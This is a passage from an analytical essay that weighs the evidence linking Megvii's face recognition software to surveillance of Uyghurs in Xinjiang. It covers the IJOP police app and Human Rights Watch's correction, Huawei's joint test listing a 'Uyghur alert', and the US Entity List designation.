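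Yin and Wang disagree about who chooses the names on the police's list and whether anyone can challenge the choice, not really about whether the cameras find wanted people. Wang's objection becomes stronger as the technology improves, because a camera that reliably finds a robber will find a petitioner just as reliably if the police list both. Megvii leaves that choice to the government, which the critics distrust.

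The critics have stronger evidence of what the authorities want than of what the cameras have achieved. Wang gave no figure for how many people had given up a protest because of the cameras, and such a number would be very hard to obtain. In early 2018 the systems worked less smoothly than either side suggests. The Washington Post found that Chongqing had already abandoned a plan to identify jaywalkers, and that residents of some apartment buildings there and in Beijing were propping open the doors that were supposed to scan their faces.

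## What the evidence shows about Megvii's part in particular systems

Most accusations linking Megvii to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's north-western region of Xinjiang, rest on a police app, a confidential product test and a US trade blacklist. Accounts of these accusations often fail to distinguish four claims that each need different evidence: that a system contains Megvii's code, that Megvii's product can do a certain thing, that Megvii supplied a product to an agency, and that the agency used the product for a given purpose.

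| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii's code is present in a system | The program's own files | Who put the code there and whether it runs |
| A Megvii product can do something | A test record, a manual or a demonstration | Whether anybody bought or used that function |
| Megvii supplied a product to an agency | Contracts or delivery records, including an integrator's | Which functions the agency switched on |
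| An agency used the product for a given purpose | Police records, system logs or witnesses | How well it worked and whether Megvii knew |

### The Face++ code in a Xinjiang police app

*China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch report from May 2019, describes a phone app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). IJOP is a police data system that combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for investigation. It could flag someone for using a phone registered to somebody else, or for using more electricity than normal. The authorities sent some of the people it flagged to "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

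The group wrote that the app "uses a facial recognition functionality by Face++" to check whether a person's face matched the photo on an identity document, and to compare the pictures on two documents. It added in a footnote that companies have to buy a licence to use Face++ in an app. It also urged Face++, among other companies, to make sure its business did not support the crackdown.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and later that year hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take it apart. The work took ten days, according to Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018). Cure53 converted the Android program back into readable source code, then altered the app so that a separate command would open each screen. Some screens opened as working forms. Others stayed blank or crashed because they needed data from a logged-in user. For those,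 Cure53 read the code to see what the screen would have sent or received. Nobody logged in, because Human Rights Watch had no username or password, and it never connected to the IJOP servers.

This method works well for finding out what an app collects, but less well for finding out which parts of it people use. For instance, Cure53 found that the form for people who had stayed abroad too long also sent the officer's identity and location, neither of which appeared on the screen. Cure53 graded its 24 findings by how certain it was that they showed a human rights violation, and labelled only three "proven". None of the 24 concerns Face++, so the claim about Megvii probably came from Human Rights Watch's own reading of the code.

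Human Rights Watch probably misread a different file in the same app. The file referred to searching books by ISBN, the number printed on their covers, and Human Rights Watch suspected that police could scan a book and check it against a list of banned titles. Cure53 found nothing else in the program that used the file. A label in it belongs to ZXing, a free barcode scanner, so the developers had probably brought it in with a ready-made component.

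### The correction of June 2019

Megvii told Human Rights Watch on 1 May 2019, the day before the group published *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, that it had no relationship with IJOP. On 27 May it added that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account written into the app's code. Human Rights Watch then checked the code again and found that the Face++ code was in the login function and was inoperable. In the corrected edition, it concluded that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it had examined, and it removed the name from its recommendations.

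The code was in the app's login function, which matters as much as the fact that it didn't work. Face recognition at login checks the person opening the app, in this case a police officer or other official. Even working code there would not have supported the original claim that officers used Megvii's technology on residents. Nobody outside the police could try out the login function in normal use without an account.

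The correction withdraws the evidence that the code was used, but not the finding that it was present. Fortune (2019) wrote that August that the allegation had "turned out to be false". This fairly describes the claim about matching faces, but could lead readers to think there had been no Face++ code at all. Megvii told prospective investors that the report had done "significant damages" to its reputation.

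Human Rights Watch kept its account of IJOP, which never depended on Megvii's involvement. Bloomberg reported in *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* that the group stood by the thrust of its work and considered its recommendations relevant to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. The corrected edition still describes the app's function for comparing faces with identity photos, but no longer attributes it to a supplier.

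The app also could not have shown whose algorithm IJOP used on its servers. According to Cure53, the app retrieves data about people picked out at checkpoints, including a captured photo, an identity card photo and a value called "similarity". Some of the face matching therefore seems to have taken place on police servers, which sent the result to the officer's phone. Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box". No published evidence shows that this system used Megvii's algorithm, but the correction, which covers one version of the app from November 2017, does not rule this out. By contrast, Human Rights Watch cites a contract that the camera maker Hikvision won in 2017 to supply equipment to IJOP.

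### Megvii's licence to CETC

One subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, supplied the wider system, IJOP. Another, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, developed the app. Human Rights Watch confirmed the developer by matching the app's digital certificate with that of another program the subsidiary had released.

Megvii had a contract with CETC. In a Bloomberg story carried by the Macau Daily Times in May 2019, Megvii described the contract as a licence to use Face++ for e-government services, such as paying bills, or for unlocking a mobile device. The company said it did not know why its technology had appeared in the police app, and that it had no access to IJOP or the national identity database.

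A developer in the CETC group may have copied licensed code from another project, or tried a face login for the police app and given up on it. Either would fit with the function being inoperable and the account unused, but nobody has published evidence for either. After the correction, FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question* reported that how the code got there "remains a mystery" and that Megvii's executives had promised worried investors they would find out what was behind the story.

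The licence is evidence that Megvii supplied Face++ to the group that built IJOP, but not that it supplied anything for IJOP. Neither side has published the contract, so the licence's stated purpose rests on Megvii's word. Human Rights Watch was able to check the point about the login code independently.

If Megvii's defence is true and it did not know why its code was in a police app, it had little control over where its licensed software ended up, and it would have struggled to keep its promise to refuse customers who abuse human rights. Megvii had licensed the code to a single large customer, without the chain of integrators that complicates its city projects.

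### The "Uyghur alert" in Huawei's test

The evidence about what Megvii's software could do is stronger. In December 2020 IPVM published a report by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and technology company, on a test it had run jointly with Megvii. The report was dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential, but Huawei had left it on its European website, where anyone could find it through Google. Huawei deleted the file shortly after IPVM asked about it.

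The purpose was to check that the two companies' products worked together. Huawei provided the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform. Megvii provided its "dynamic" face recognition software, which works on live video. The system ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4 graphics processors. Huawei went through dozens of what it called basic functions of Megvii's software and noted whether each passed. One that passed was "Uyghur alert". Elsewhere in the report, Huawei noted that the software could also determine "ethnicity" when analyzing a face's attributes.

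This kind of alert does not need a watchlist, because attribute analysis puts every face into a category, such as an age group, without identifying the person. An alert set for one ethnic category can go off for anyone the software places in it, whether or not they are a suspect, so Yin Qi's defence of police cameras, that they help "catch bad guys", does not apply. Better accuracy would not solve the problem, but only reduce the number of people of other ethnicities the police stopped by mistake.

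The document is hard to dismiss as evidence of capability. A business partner wrote it for technical purposes almost three years before it became public, and had no obvious reason to invent a function that would embarrass both companies. Huawei did not dispute that it was genuine. However, IPVM's account of the test gives no error rate or number of faces, so a "pass" may mean only that the alert appeared when it was supposed to. It is unknown how reliably the software could tell Uyghurs from other people.

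Huawei replied that the report was "simply a test" and that the software had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain but did not report an answer. Huawei could know about its own sales but perhaps not about Megvii's, and Megvii could have sold the same software to run on another company's servers. A week later, Huawei said it was investigating the matter.

Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" but would not discuss the document on the record. It had made a similar statement the year before to the South China Morning Post for *Why one of China’s largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* (2019), saying that its products match people to a given database. That fairly describes a watchlist but not ethnicity analysis.

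The general denial is hard to reconcile with a function named after one ethnic group. A more innocent explanation is that Megvii may have made a general classifier for many attributes, and Huawei may have written the list of functions for police buyers, so that the "Uyghur alert" was the general alert set to one value. But Megvii did not offer this explanation, and even if it is correct, the software labelled people by ethnicity.

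### From a test to a police force

The Huawei report does not name a city, police force or other place where the software was used. Huawei offered a Megvii face recognition product on its online marketplace and mentioned there that the two companies had completed a joint test, but IPVM could not establish whether this product was the version in the report. By then, IPVM had identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used software to detect Uyghurs. It named Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, the three largest Chinese camera makers, as companies that offered such software, but did not connect any of the departments to Megvii.

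In April 2019, well before the Huawei document came to light, The New York Times identified Megvii and several competitors as companies offering Uyghur recognition, according to IPVM. Together, the newspaper's report and the Huawei document make it likely that Megvii had such a function and was willing to sell it. Neither shows that a particular police force bought it from Megvii, let alone that officers acted on its alerts.

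Police standards show what data the buyers wanted. GA/T 1400, the Chinese police standard for video and image databases, has a field for ethnicity in its records of people and faces. Megvii lists GB/T 1400 among the standards its current cameras support, and probably means this one. The field makes it easy to store and search for ethnicity, but a camera that follows the standard may not be able to recognise ethnicity itself. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so police can fill in the field from their own files once they know who somebody is.

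IPVM concluded that the collaboration further proved that many Chinese surveillance companies are "deeply implicated in Uyghur repression". For Megvii, that goes beyond what the document supports. The test shows that Megvii's software had a tool suited to ethnic profiling. That is open to serious criticism whether or not anyone bought the tool, but repression also requires someone to use it. The US State Department's human rights report later mentioned the "Uyghur alarm", citing media reports from December 2020, but this repeated the same evidence and should not count as a second source.

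### The US Entity List

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Megvii to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and for most goods officials refuse by default. The restriction covers advanced chips, including those from Nvidia, whose processors had run the Huawei test.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), covers 28 organisations. Twenty are police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional public security bureau and a police college. The other eight are companies, including Megvii, Hikvision and Yitu. The bureau gives the same reason for listing all 28, that they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim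 minorities. The only distinction it makes is that it accuses the police bodies of engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies of "enabling" such activities.

The bureau cites no evidence specific to Megvii in its explanation. It does not identify a Megvii product, a contract or a police force that the company supplied, and it does not mention IJOP or Human Rights Watch. The legal test requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", so officials should have had some facts about each company, but the bureau did not publish them. The test is also fairly easy to meet, because it covers organisations that merely pose a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities.

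The listing is still some evidence. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, decide on additions by majority vote, and they may have seen intelligence that the public has not. But outsiders cannot tell whether the officials believed that Megvii had supplied police in Xinjiang, had built a product suited to profiling Uyghurs, or both. A company's continued presence on the list is little further evidence, because removing it takes a unanimous vote.

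The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this appeared to be the first time the bureau had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control. The bureau therefore did not have to show that Megvii had used American technology in Xinjiang.

The listing came four months after Human Rights Watch's correction, but Bloomberg's June article on the correction said the Trump administration was reportedly already considering a ban on Megvii and four other Chinese companies. The original report may have drawn officials' attention to Megvii, or they may have had other grounds from the start. The notice does not establish whether the listing rested on the withdrawn claim.

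Megvii said it "strongly objects" to the decision, according to Reuters' *Goldman evaluating role in China’s Megvii IPO after US blacklist*. It told Fortune (2019) that there were "no grounds" for the listing, which it blamed on a misunderstanding of the company and its technology. Yin told employees in an internal memo that Megvii would "fight" the decision, Biometric Update reported.

The best public evidence that Megvii did business in Xinjiang is a statement it made to Fortune in its own defence, that projects there had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. That 1% was about 14 million yuan, a small sum for Megvii but enough to pay for nearly twenty purchases the size of the one the Luoyang police made in 2023. Megvii did not say who the customers were. They may have included police, but City IoT also has other customers, and some of the money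 may have come from other parts of the company.

The absence of revenue from Xinjiang in the first half of 2019 does not show that customers there had stopped using Megvii's products. Cameras and servers installed in 2018 would have kept working in 2019 without bringing Megvii any new income. Megvii also tends to complete city projects late in the year, so it is not unusual for a region with only a few projects to produce no revenue in the first half.

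The US Treasury, citing the surveillance of ethnic minorities, added Megvii in December 2021 to a list that bars Americans from trading in the public securities of certain Chinese companies. The US Defense Department named Megvii a "Chinese military company" in January 2024 and removed it from that list a year later. The list concerns links to the Chinese military, so the removal does not bear on Xinjiang. SpyLedger, an online database of surveillance companies, shows two government designations of Megvii as active. One is the Entity List and the other is probably the Treasury's. The entry is undated, so it is weak evidence of Megvii's status in late 2026.
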